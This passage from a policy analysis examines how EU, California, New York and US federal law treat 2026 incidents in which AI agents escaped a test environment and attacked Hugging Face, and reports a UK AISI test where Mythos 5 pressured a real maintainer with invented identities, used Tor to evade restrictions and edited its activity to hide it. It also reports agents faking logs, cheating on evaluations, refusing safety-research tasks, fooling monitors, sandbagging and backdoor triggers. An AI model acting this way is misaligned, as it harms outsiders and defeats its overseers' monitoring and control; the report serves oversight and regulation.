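Article 55 also removes some of the advantage that negligence law gives a developer that never tests its model, because failing to evaluate the model is itself a breach. Regulators may still struggle to show that an evaluation was inadequate, because the code lets each developer set its own criteria for acceptable risk. A developer could test conscientiously, decide that a 1% chance of an escape was tolerable and go ahead.

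Signatories have between two and 15 days, depending on the type of serious incident, to send an initial report after learning that their model was involved. For a serious cybersecurity breach, the limit is five days. If that period began on 20 July, when OpenAI and Hugging Face connected their investigations, a report would have been due by 25 July. But OpenAI staff had seen agents take control of an internal server on 5 July. It is debatable whether that was already a serious breach, since the agents had not yet entered anyone else's systems.

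### Whether the exemption covers a test that escapes

Article 2(8) of the Act exempts "any research, testing or development activity" on AI systems or models before they reach the market or enter service. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions.

Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, thinks this puts the July break-ins outside the Act. He told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). He considers it "a bit of a stretch" to treat an agent's escape as the company putting it into service. The Act's text supports him well. It defines real-world testing as a trial of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory to gather data, whereas OpenAI was trying to keep its agents contained, although its efforts were inadequate.

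The other side has several arguments, and they differ in strength.

An unnamed Commission official told Euronews that the Commission won't enforce the Act during testing, but can enforce it if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened in the Hugging Face break-in. The Commission compares such an escape to a virus leaking from a laboratory. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute similarly told MLex (2026) that the exemption can't create a "regulatory black hole" for agents that get out.

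This makes sense as policy, since outsiders need protection from a failed test as much as from a faulty product. But the legal argument has a gap, because a company can only breach a duty it had at the time. If the Act did not apply to OpenAI's tests on 7 July, OpenAI had no duty under it to isolate the agents that day, and their escape on 8 July can't create one retrospectively.

*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a different argument, which people familiar with the Commission's plans gave Bloomberg, that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. This avoids the gap, because OpenAI and Anthropic already sell powerful models in Europe and so have to assess risks. Article 55 also expressly covers risks from a model's *development*, which would have little effect if everything before release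 were exempt. Scannell could reply that Article 55 covers the development of models that companies go on to sell. OpenAI withdrew the research model that carried out most of the attack, and may never sell it.

The Commission also told MLex that using a model internally might count as placing it on the market. Recital 97 partly supports this reading. It excludes models used for purely internal processes only if those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and people's rights are not affected. The agents reached five customer datasets at Hugging Face, and if any contained Europeans' personal data, OpenAI would have trouble meeting the second condition. The guidelines on Article 5 go further and treat even in-house development of a system as putting it into service, which the Future of Privacy Forum finds difficult to reconcile with the research exemption.

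The simplest argument against applying the exemption may be that some of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also offered to customers. The exemption covers only testing before release, so if European customers already had that model in July, OpenAI's duties for it applied whatever the purpose of the test. This argument would cover only a small part of the attack, but a regulator needs only one breach to impose a fine.

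Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, wants the Commission to explain its interpretation quickly. The Commission plans to assess incidents case by case, which he says does not provide enough legal certainty. If the exemption is as broad as Scannell believes, Lagodinsky thinks the Act needs updating, because the danger begins when a capable model exists, not when a company sells it.

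He is right that the current boundary is awkwardly placed. The Act requires developers to find out how dangerous their models are, and for some dangers they can do that only by letting the models attempt the dangerous behaviour. A rule triggered only by escapes would penalise a developer whose model escaped during a test, but not one that tested just as carelessly and was lucky. A clear duty to isolate dangerous tests from the start would treat both developers the same way.

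### The Commission's inquiries since July

The Commission could enforce the rules on general-purpose models from 2 August 2026, about three weeks after the Hugging Face break-in. It was already talking to OpenAI and Anthropic about the incidents by then, according to ARY News' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026). By early September it had sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies worldwide, which MLex describes as its first regulatory step under the Act.

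In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating the two companies over the hacks. Both had voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, told an expert panel on 9 October that the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models. One topic was security, including whether companies run their models in environments that the models can't break out of (Constantin, 2026, *'AI must remain under human direction'*).

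Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies and might open them that month or in January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. As of 6 December, it had not announced formal proceedings or found that either company broke the law.

If it does, the maximum fine under the rules for general-purpose models is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €30 billion, that would be €900 million, far more than the penalties California seems likely to win from OpenAI. Article 93 also lets the Commission order a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026) reports that the AI Office can restrict a model's sale, although Scannell told MLex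 that it cannot and that fines are the limit of its powers. Such an order would do little about a research model that OpenAI has never sold.

OpenAI could also object that the break-in happened before the Commission had the power to fine it. The duties had applied since August 2025, but a court might hesitate to let the Commission punish conduct from before it had that power. The information requests avoid this difficulty because, as The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* explains, a company can be fined just for refusing to answer one.

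## California's and New York's incident laws: writing a definition of unrequested AI behaviour

Under the EU AI Act, reporting serious incidents is one duty among many. California and New York rely on reports much more heavily, so their legislators had to define precisely which events they wanted reported, including a model acting on its own. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has applied since 1 January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which the state rewrote in March 2026, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both laws use a definition so narrow that California's emergency office did not think the Hugging Face break-in met it.

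### What a developer has to report

Both laws apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, ten times the level at which the AI Act presumes systemic risk. Developers must report any "critical safety incident". AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces California's list of four kinds, and the amended RAISE Act, as published by the New York State Senate, copies it. One kind is theft of or tampering with a model's weights that leads to death or injury. The other three can involve a model acting on its own:

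| Incident | Key words | Harm required | Exception for tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | "Loss of control of a frontier model" | Death or bodily injury | None |
| Deception | "Deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to subvert its controls or monitoring | None, but the manner must show "materially increased catastrophic risk" | "An evaluation designed to elicit this behavior" |
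| Catastrophe | "Evading the control of its frontier developer or user", or a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage | None |

Neither law defines "loss of control" or "deceptive techniques", and the harm thresholds produce some odd results. If an agent escapes its developer's control and stops a lift so suddenly that a passenger breaks a wrist, the developer must file a report. The developer doesn't have to report it if the agent instead destroys business records worth $900 million without hurting anyone or deceiving its developer. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, legislators had narrowed some categories to incidents that "actually result in harm".

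Both laws define a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" one, so a developer could argue that a disaster nobody could have foreseen doesn't qualify. That argument would probably fail for a cyberattack, since the legislators named cyberattacks. The imagined balance disorder from talking to a chatbot would fall outside both laws even if it were foreseeable, because causing it is neither a listed crime nor an evasion of control.

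California gives developers 15 days to report an incident after "discovering" it. New York gives them 72 hours, starting when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough facts to reasonably believe so. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) quotes a memo in which Governor Kathy Hochul mentioned only the developer's own determination. Under that wording, a firm could have postponed the deadline by postponing its decision. The reasonable-belief wording is an improvement, but it still doesn't cover a firm that collects no facts. In both states, a developer that discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

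Both laws penalise developers for failing to report an incident, but neither makes the incident itself an offence. The maximum penalty in California is $1 million per violation. In New York it is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Only the state's attorney general can seek these penalties, and only from developers with annual revenue above $500 million. For a company just over that threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of revenue.

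New York's law gives victims little help. It creates no right to sue, and it preserves a developer's argument that "another person, entity, or factor" was responsible for the harm. A developer might try to argue that the agent's autonomy was such a "factor", a defense that California's AB 316 forbids.

### Was the Hugging Face break-in reportable?

Jonathan Snow of the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the break-in "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. Nobody was injured and the damage was far below $1 billion, so only the deception category could apply. Arnold and Llerena (2026) checked each part of that category in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, the month the break-in became public.

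Arnold and Llerena thought the exception for tests probably didn't apply, but KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* says the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. The law's wording supports Arnold and Llerena. It exempts an evaluation designed to elicit "this behavior", meaning deception of the developer, whereas OpenAI designed its test to elicit hacking. If OpenAI had instead tested whether an agent could hide from its monitors when asked to, successful hiding would have been exempt.

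Arnold and Llerena were less sure about the deception requirement, because in July the public didn't know whether the agents had tried to hide anything. Mission Local reports that METR's investigators later found that agents had faked parts of their own activity logs, which makes the requirement much easier to satisfy.

The remaining requirement is that the behaviour demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". Arnold and Llerena considered this the hardest to meet, because the break-in fell far short of mass injury or billion-dollar losses. One could reasonably argue that it was met, since the law lists unsupervised cyberattacks as a route to catastrophe and these agents had just carried one out against an outside company. But the law doesn't specify a baseline for the increase in risk, so a reluctant developer can always answer that the incident revealed nothing new.

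Arnold and Llerena also point out that the reporting requirement is circular. A developer or regulator may need a full investigation to tell whether an agent deceived anyone or became more dangerous, but the report is supposed to provide the information that prompts that investigation. Even when a report is required, it only has to include the date, a short description, the reasons the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use of the model.

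The difference in deadlines could have mattered in July. On the 5th, OpenAI's responders found that agents had taken control of an internal software store. If that had counted as an incident and New York's law had been in force, a report would have been due on 8 July, three days before agents began running commands on Hugging Face's servers. Under California's 15-day deadline, it would have been due on 20 July, a week after the agents had left.

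A developer can break either law without an incident if it fails to follow its own published safety framework. The framework must cover risks from internal use, including a model "circumventing oversight mechanisms". In February 2026 a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of releasing a model without safeguards that its framework required, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI disputes this. As with the claim about broken promises in California's suit, proving this accusation doesn't require showing what an agent intended. But the company writes the promises, and it may make fewer of them after one embarrassing case.

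### The clause on unrequested behaviour that New York repealed

Neither law mentions behaviour that no user requested. California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, did mention it, as did the RAISE Act as New York's legislature first passed it in June 2025. Both counted a model acting on its own "other than at the request of a user" as an incident if this showed an increased risk of critical harm. The March 2026 amendment replaced New York's version with the list of incidents in California's law. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes the amendment as bringing the two states' laws into closer alignment.

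Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both California bills, told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the break-in. He has an interest in saying so, but he is probably right, because nobody asked the agents to attack Hugging Face and some increase in risk is easier to show than a material one.

The repealed words are also too broad, because an agent is useful largely for doing things its user didn't spell out. Someone who asks an agent to book a train ticket hasn't asked it to compare prices on three websites, reject a ticket with a tight connection or save a copy of the receipt. Without the condition about increased risk, the clause would have covered millions of harmless acts like these a day, so almost every case would have depended on that condition.

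### Four ways to define the forbidden category

Suppose a developer tests an agent by asking it to repair a hotel-booking program on a machine that is supposed to be isolated, but somebody has left a network connection open. The agent finds a hotel chain's password in an old file, logs in to the chain's server and copies a working version of the program. A legislature that wanted to forbid this could define the forbidden behaviour by its *origin* (the developer didn't specify it), by *surprise* (nobody predicted it), by a *list of acts*, or by the *permissions* the agent exceeded.

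| Definition | The hotel break-in | What it misses | What it wrongly includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin | Caught | Acts covered by a vague instruction, such as "do whatever it takes" | Nearly everything a trained model does |
| Surprise | Caught the first time only | Every danger that people already know about | Welcome discoveries, such as a faster repair |
| List of acts, including entering a computer without its owner's permission | Caught | Harmful acts that nobody thought to list | Honest mistakes, such as following a public link to a page meant to be private |
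| Permissions | Caught | Harm that an agent does with the access it has | Trivial oversteps, such as opening a file in the wrong folder |

Defining the category by origin fails because developers specify so little of what a trained model does. The agent may also have renamed a file during the repair, and nobody specified that either. A legislature can exclude such trivial acts by setting a minimum level of harm, but then the outcome depends almost entirely on the harm rather than the origin. A developer could also protect itself by giving vaguer instructions, which the law should discourage.

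Lists are clearer, and SB 53 keeps its list short by referring to conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft "if the conduct had been committed by a human". This covers any method an agent might invent. But theft normally requires an intention to deprive the owner of something, so a court would have to ignore that element or decide what the agent intended. Rhode Island's bill deals with this problem by presuming the intention a human would have had.

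A list can also miss early warnings, such as the notes that OpenAI's agents left for one another in the software store. A legislator would probably not have thought to forbid those by name, but a definition based on permissions would have covered them, because the store was only for installing packages.

Permissions are also relatively easy to check. A computer can compare each thing an agent tries to open with a written list of what it may open, without anyone interpreting the agent's reasoning. The rule would need to require permission from the computer's owner as well as from the developer. Otherwise a developer could authorise its agents to enter strangers' machines. The rule would also need to stop developers from granting agents access to everything, perhaps by limiting access to what each task requires.

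This approach doesn't cover harm that an AI causes without forbidden access. The refund chatbot was allowed to write to customers, the pricing programs to set prices, and ChatGPT to agree with people. For an agent in a test environment, rules based on permissions, backed by a short list of serious acts, would probably work best. Chatbots and pricing programs need rules based on effects, such as the EU's ban on manipulation or Harrington's proposed ban on collusive pricing rules.

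### Why a ban on surprises defeats itself

A ban on unforeseen behaviour can't work as a lasting rule. Suppose the hotel break-in is the first of its kind and a regulator fines the developer. The regulator has to explain what the agent did, and once it publishes the decision, every developer knows that an agent under test might log in to an outside computer with a password it finds. The next such break-in is no longer unforeseen, so the ban doesn't cover it. The ban can punish each kind of behaviour only once, and it punishes the developer that had the least chance of preventing it.

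If the regulator tried to save the ban by describing each event in more detail, the ban would cover all of the model's behaviour, because everything is new when described in enough detail, as with the Edinburgh lamp. The next agent, for example, will use a different password on a different server.

A developer could also avoid the ban by publishing a list of 10,000 things its agents could conceivably do, since none of them would then be a surprise. European product law can reject a similar trick that uses warnings, but only because its test for a defect doesn't depend on what the maker predicted.

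Surprise is more useful as a reason to require a report than as a reason to ban a behaviour. A government doesn't need a hundred reports of the same well-understood fault, but a ban on break-ins should still apply however many have already happened. Arnold and Llerena propose that developers report information that is unexpected, that indicates advanced abilities in fields such as biology and hacking, or that reveals a failure of safety or security. They accept that some events will become less important to report once people understand them, and want agencies to be able to revise the list.

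### Attempts to widen California's law

OpenAI opposed SB 1047 and supported SB 53 only after Newsom had signed it, but on 21 August it asked California to strengthen the law. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (2026), the company wants developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could "bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise confidential information. This wording defines the category by what the model does, and the word "could" means that nobody has to be hurt first. It would cover the attack on Hugging Face but not the takeover on 5 July, because the software store belonged to OpenAI rather than to a third party.

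In *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, says such duties could protect OpenAI from competition by raising smaller competitors' costs, though he also thinks the safeguards may be necessary. A revenue threshold like the one SB 53 already uses for its heavier duties would answer much of his objection.

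The legislative session ended on 31 August, apparently without the change. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) reports that California did adopt a framework for independent audits of AI. On 7 December, state senators introduced bills that would go further. One would place outside safety auditors in major AI companies and extend the state's rules to more companies and to model development (Washenko, *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies*, 2026). The package would also impose a moratorium on self-improving AI and require emergency shutdown plans (KTVU, *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills*).

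Every year, a state department must review SB 53's definitions of a frontier model and of the developers the law covers. But it has no duty to review the definition of a critical safety incident, which excluded the break-in.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a federal bill on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026)). The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would apply to companies that earn at least $500 million a year from AI systems whose training would cost more than $100 million in computing power. The bill would require that these companies be able to shut those systems down and that they report a "covered incident" within 15 days of becoming aware of it. After an incident, the Secretary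 of Homeland Security could order a company to restrict or shut down a system.

The fines are much larger than the states'. A company could owe up to $2 million for each day of a violation and $20 million for each day it defied an order. A report 15 days late could therefore cost $30 million, compared with $1 million in California.

The bill combines several of the definitions above. It covers conduct "unintended by a developer or operator" that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage. It also covers interference with a shutdown instruction, concealment from a monitoring system, and a "loss-of-control scenario", in which a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. None of these three has to cause any harm. Read literally, the last would include the refund chatbot if it ran on a large enough model, because the chatbot pursued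 customers' clicks instead of solving their problems. The bill's examples are more serious, such as a system altering its own safety restrictions, and a court might use them to interpret the definition more narrowly.

The bill covers only incidents that happen outside "red-teaming or other structured testing". Its definition of red-teaming requires a controlled environment, so a regulator could argue that OpenAI's test stopped qualifying when the agents reached the internet. But the bill doesn't require this for "other structured testing", and OpenAI could say that its test was still structured. The draft on Lieu's website is time-stamped 13 July, three days before Hugging Face announced the attack, so its drafters were probably not thinking about an escape from a test.

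Semafor notes that a shutdown requirement may be hard to carry out, because advanced models have already tried to copy themselves elsewhere, hide their motives and disable the kill switch. The July break-in suggests that a company may also fail to use the switch because it hasn't noticed anything wrong. OpenAI could have stopped its agents at any time, but it didn't know what they were doing to Hugging Face.

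### Red lines and the burden of proof

Other proposals would forbid particular behaviours. In September 2025, more than 200 scientists, politicians and other public figures launched the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which asks governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things AI must never do. Its suggestions include bans on systems that copy themselves without human authorisation and on systems that people can't shut down. Less than a month before the deadline, governments do not appear to have agreed.

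Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, has long supported red lines of this kind. In 2023 he told a US Senate subcommittee that systems should have a kill switch, which operators must use if a system breaks into other computers or replicates itself. He also argues that developers should have to show, before releasing a system, that it will not cross the lines. Makers of aircraft, medicines and nuclear power stations already have to provide evidence of safety before release. Under Russell's approach, a victim or regulator would no longer have to prove that the developer should have foreseen a break-in.

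The main objection is that nobody can yet prove this about a large trained model. Engineers have to rely on tests, and showing that a behaviour is rare takes a very large number of them. If an agent completes N independent test tasks without a break-in, the developer can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/N. Showing that the agent breaks in less than once in ten million tasks would therefore take about 30 million tasks with no break-ins. The calculation also assumes that the agent behaves the same way in tests as in ordinary use, which may not be true.

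Russell answers that if a developer can't show its product is safe, that is a reason not to release it. This position is consistent, and most people would want regulators to treat a new reactor the same way. But a law that demanded anything close to proof would take every current frontier model off the market, even for low-risk uses. Instead of proof of safety, medicines regulators accept trial evidence that the benefits outweigh the risks, and then watch for side effects.

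Demanding proof about the test environment is more realistic than demanding it about the agent's behaviour. An engineer can't prove that an agent will never try to reach Hugging Face, but can physically disconnect the test machine so that any attempt fails. In *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (Kahn and Forlini, 2026), Sridhar Iyer of the security company Versa similarly argues that security controls must stay outside the model and apply whatever its instructions were. Disconnection suits dangerous tests much better than released agents, which need access to other people's websites and computers to be useful.

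### Whether federal law has displaced the state laws

No federal law appears to have displaced SB 53 or the RAISE Act. A federal statute could override SB 53, but Congress has not passed one. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, the federal government has "actively opposed" state regulation of frontier AI. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order can't repeal a state statute. In November 2026 the Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify*, whose contributors include Ziosi (2026), was still advising California on how to implement SB 53, and noted that the law had inspired similar ones in New York and Illinois.

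Both states would let developers follow federal reporting rules instead of state ones if the federal rules are at least as strict and state officials approve them. No suitable federal rule exists yet, because Trump's June 2026 order only invites companies to share models with the government before release. The Kill Switch Act will lapse in early January, when the current Congress ends, unless both chambers pass it first. OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, expects the next Congress to take up a national law with mandatory safety standards, according to The Next Web.

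## The UK AI Security Institute's July 2026 test: what evaluations can reveal about unexpected behaviour

A law against unexpected AI behaviour, or a duty to report it, is useful only if somebody notices the behaviour. The UK AI Security Institute, a research organisation within the British government, tests advanced models partly to find dangerous behaviour before the public encounters it. In late July 2026, agents the Institute was testing spent up to three days trying to deceive and attack strangers on the internet before its staff noticed.

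### Ten runs out of 122

The tests took place on *cyber ranges*, simulated computer networks where an agent has to get past defences to retrieve protected data. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, staff were comparing an old range with a new one, using seven models in 122 runs. They gave the agents open internet access to let them download tools, as a human attacker would, and turned off the developers' filters against hacking.

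In ten runs, an agent went beyond the test and acted against real people and organisations on the live internet. The Institute counted 19 such actions. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them in nine of its 43 runs, as Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms. GPT-5.6 Sol, which also played a part in the Hugging Face break-in, took the other two in one of its 35 runs. The other five models did nothing similar in their combined 44 runs.

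In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press one maintainer to accept the code. When somebody challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. It also sent people messages and files meant to make them, or their AI coding assistants, run harmful code. One agent left public notes offering to cooperate with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used accounts it had left behind. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that Mythos 5 also mistook two unconnected developers for legitimate targets because of coincidental matches in keywords and network records.

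The maintainer refused the code, and the Institute found no evidence of real-world harm. It discovered the activity on the morning of 28 July, when its general security monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. The agent had used Tor to get around restrictions on GitHub, the site that hosted the project. Staff stopped every run within an hour of the alert. But nothing was monitoring the evaluation itself, so if the agent hadn't needed Tor, the Institute might have found out much later.

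The Institute had given these agents internet access, so they did not escape from anything. It had not told them to leave outsiders alone, because it had not been clear that models with safety training needed that instruction. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also made the challenge look impossible to solve by the intended route. That mistake can't fully explain the misbehaviour, because agents also misbehaved in some runs where the instructions were correct.

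The Institute paused its riskiest tests. By 1 October it had restricted internet access, begun monitoring evaluations as they run and changed how it designs them, and it could resume most of its testing, according to UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). It also searched about 40,000 transcripts of past tests for similar behaviour, iTnews reports.

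The Institute wrote that the behaviour reached "an extent and severity we did not anticipate". That is believable, but it doesn't make the behaviour unforeseeable. On 21 July, four days before the incident began, the Institute had reported cheating in all of its hacking evaluations. Constantin (2026) pointed out the next day, in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, that most of the five models wouldn't admit to cheating when asked. OpenAI had also just told the public about Hugging Face. Nobody had seen an agent invent people to pressure a volunteer, but it was already known that an agent under test might attack outsiders. The Institute concedes that it had accepted the risk of open internet access for earlier models and "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough".

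### Looking for behaviour that nobody has imagined

An evaluator worried about a particular danger can write a test for it and decide in advance what counts as failure. This doesn't work for behaviour nobody has thought of. Evaluators instead have to get the AI to produce a lot of behaviour and look through it for anything odd.

*Open-ended testing* puts a model in a realistic situation and leaves it free to act. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) used invented scenarios like this and found models sabotaging code and assisting fraud. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four models acting as coding assistants would sabotage safety research. They found no confirmed sabotage, but two of the models often refused safety-research tasks. A scenario can reveal any behaviour it allows, but not behaviour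 that depends on a situation nobody built. For example, tests set in a bank may not show what an agent would do with a hospital's records.

Evaluators also read *transcripts*, which record each step an agent took and often its written reasoning. The Institute used them to identify the 19 actions after the alert showed where to look. AI reviewers can do much of the reading, and they do it well when the question is precise. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026), the paper that introduced the hacking tasks OpenAI was using in July, used two AI judges to assess whether each successful attack had exploited the intended flaw. Human experts checked 58 cases, and one judge agreed with them in all 58 and the other in 56. An open question such as "Did anything strange happen here?" is much harder to answer. Reviewers can also miss whole batches of transcripts, as Anthropic did when its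 first search of its records left out a set containing a fourth incident.

*Elicitation* means trying to bring out the most a model can do, for example by turning off filters and allowing more time. With OpenAI's normal filters on, GPT-5.5 got no further than its first attempted action in 88% of the ExploitGym tasks. When Wang and colleagues allowed six hours per task, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 made almost no progress after the first 30 minutes, while its Mythos Preview was still solving new tasks after two hours. A two-hour test would have measured Opus 4.6 fairly but underestimated Mythos Preview. Elicitation doesn't measure a model's propensities, which need a separate kind of test, described in UK AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment*. A model might also hide its ability by deliberately underperforming. UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work* reports that the Institute has tried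 ten methods of detecting this.

Researchers can study a model's *internal workings* by examining the numbers it computes while it acts. They look for patterns associated with, for example, treating a situation as a test. Such patterns may be present even when the written reasoning contains no reference to a test. However, researchers can recognise only patterns they have learned to interpret, and outsiders rarely have the necessary access.

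*Monitoring after release* covers far more situations than any laboratory could invent, but it often catches a behaviour only after it has harmed someone. Many monitors are AI models that read an agent's actions and reasoning, and a plausible excuse can mislead them. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, by the Institute's researchers (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), notes that one of Anthropic's monitors would probably have missed an earlier incident, because the model's reasoning justified its actions. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) found that many of the properties that make agents possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than the Institute had expected.

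### How much 122 clean runs would prove

If n independent runs produce no failures, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. When a fault appears with probability p in each run, the chance of n clean runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives p as about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3. After 122 clean runs, the upper limit is about 2.5%, which would still allow about 25,000 failures in a million uses.

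The table shows how easily 122 runs could miss rarer faults. The last column assumes $35 per run, roughly what Wang and colleagues estimated for GPT-5.5 on an average hacking task.

| The fault appears once in | Chance that 122 runs miss it | Expected number in a million uses | Runs needed for a 95% chance of seeing it | Cost of those runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 runs | 29% | 10,000 | 300 | $10,500 |
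| 1,000 runs | 89% | 1,000 | 3,000 | $105,000 |
| 10,000 runs | 98.8% | 100 | 30,000 | $1 million |
| 1,000,000 runs | 99.99% | 1 | 3 million | $105 million |

The five models that behaved well in July had far fewer than 122 runs each. If they shared the 44 runs about equally, each had around nine, and nine clean runs are compatible with a failure rate as high as 28%. Mythos 5 misbehaved in 21% of its runs, and a model with the same failure rate would complete nine runs without misbehaving about 12% of the time.

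These calculations are also too optimistic, because the runs weren't fully independent. Some agents used accounts that earlier agents had left on GitHub, so one run's misbehaviour made another's easier. Even independent runs of the same challenge reveal little about other tasks. A developer could ask an agent to repair the same hotel-booking program 30,000 times and learn almost nothing about how it would behave when asked to book a train.

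### Two surprises from before July

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples of an assistant writing code with security flaws without telling the user. They then asked the model a selected set of questions unrelated to programming. About 20% of its answers were badly misaligned, such as dangerous advice or claims that AI should enslave humans, whereas the original model gave no such answers. Researchers call this broad change in behaviour after narrow training *emergent misalignment*. The effect largely disappeared when the users in the training examples had asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a security class.

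In another version of the experiment, the code was insecure only when the user's request contained a particular phrase. The trained model misbehaved broadly when that phrase appeared and seemed mostly normal otherwise. A tester who didn't know the phrase could have run very many ordinary tests without finding the problem.

Researchers later found a similar effect in a model that learned to cheat on a developer's real coding tasks. The model did worse on all six of their tests for misaligned behaviour from about the time it began cheating successfully. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) mentions an Anthropic study from August 2026 with the same pattern.

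The original result is one of the better AI analogies to the asbestos-cement cover that fell into the cyanide. Before 2025, a developer could plausibly have said that nobody expected training a model on flawed code to make it give hostile advice about everyday life. Now that the research is public, a developer whose training data has this kind of fault would find that much harder to argue.

*ExploitGym* appeared in May 2026, two months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face while working on ExploitGym tasks. Each task gives an agent a known flaw in a real program and asks it to turn the flaw into a working attack, which it proves by retrieving a hidden code. GPT-5.5 retrieved the code in 210 tasks but used a different flaw from the assigned one in 90 of them. Mythos Preview retrieved it in 226 and used a different flaw in 69. Usually the agent had come across an easier flaw nearby.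 In a few cases it concluded that the assigned flaw was useless and searched the program for a new one.

The test shows that the agents would abandon the assigned method when another one led to the code, but not that they would attack anybody else, because all of this happened inside the test environment, on machines they had permission to attack. Wang and colleagues also warned that some of the flaws might be impossible to exploit, and the Institute suspects that near-impossible tasks push models towards forbidden solutions. Two of the paper's authors worked at OpenAI, so the company could hardly claim it had no access to these findings. In the same month, *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reported that leading models cheat on tests spontaneously, and sorted the weaknesses that allow this into eight recurring patterns.

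In 2022 researchers at Google and elsewhere reported that some abilities emerged suddenly as models grew. Others argued the following year that the scoring often created this impression. A model that gets each of 30 steps right 90% of the time completes the whole task about 4% of the time, while one that gets each step right 99% of the time completes it 74% of the time. This debate was about what models could do, and it now matters mainly as history. In July 2026 both OpenAI and the Institute knew that their agents could hack, but were surprised by whom they attacked.

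### When a model suspects that it is being tested

After the incident, Järviniemi and colleagues built 100 simulated hacking challenges to find out how common the behaviour was. Another AI model simulated the internet, so nothing an agent did could reach a real person. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to somebody outside the challenge and, when it didn't, the main reason found in its written reasoning.

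| Model | Attempted delivery | Main reason for not attacking |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
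| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Opus 5.5's perfect score is more reassuring than GPT-5.5's. GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because the attack looked difficult, so it might have gone ahead if the attack had been easier. In a reconstruction of the original incident, it frequently continued the attack, while Opus 5.5 again didn't attack.

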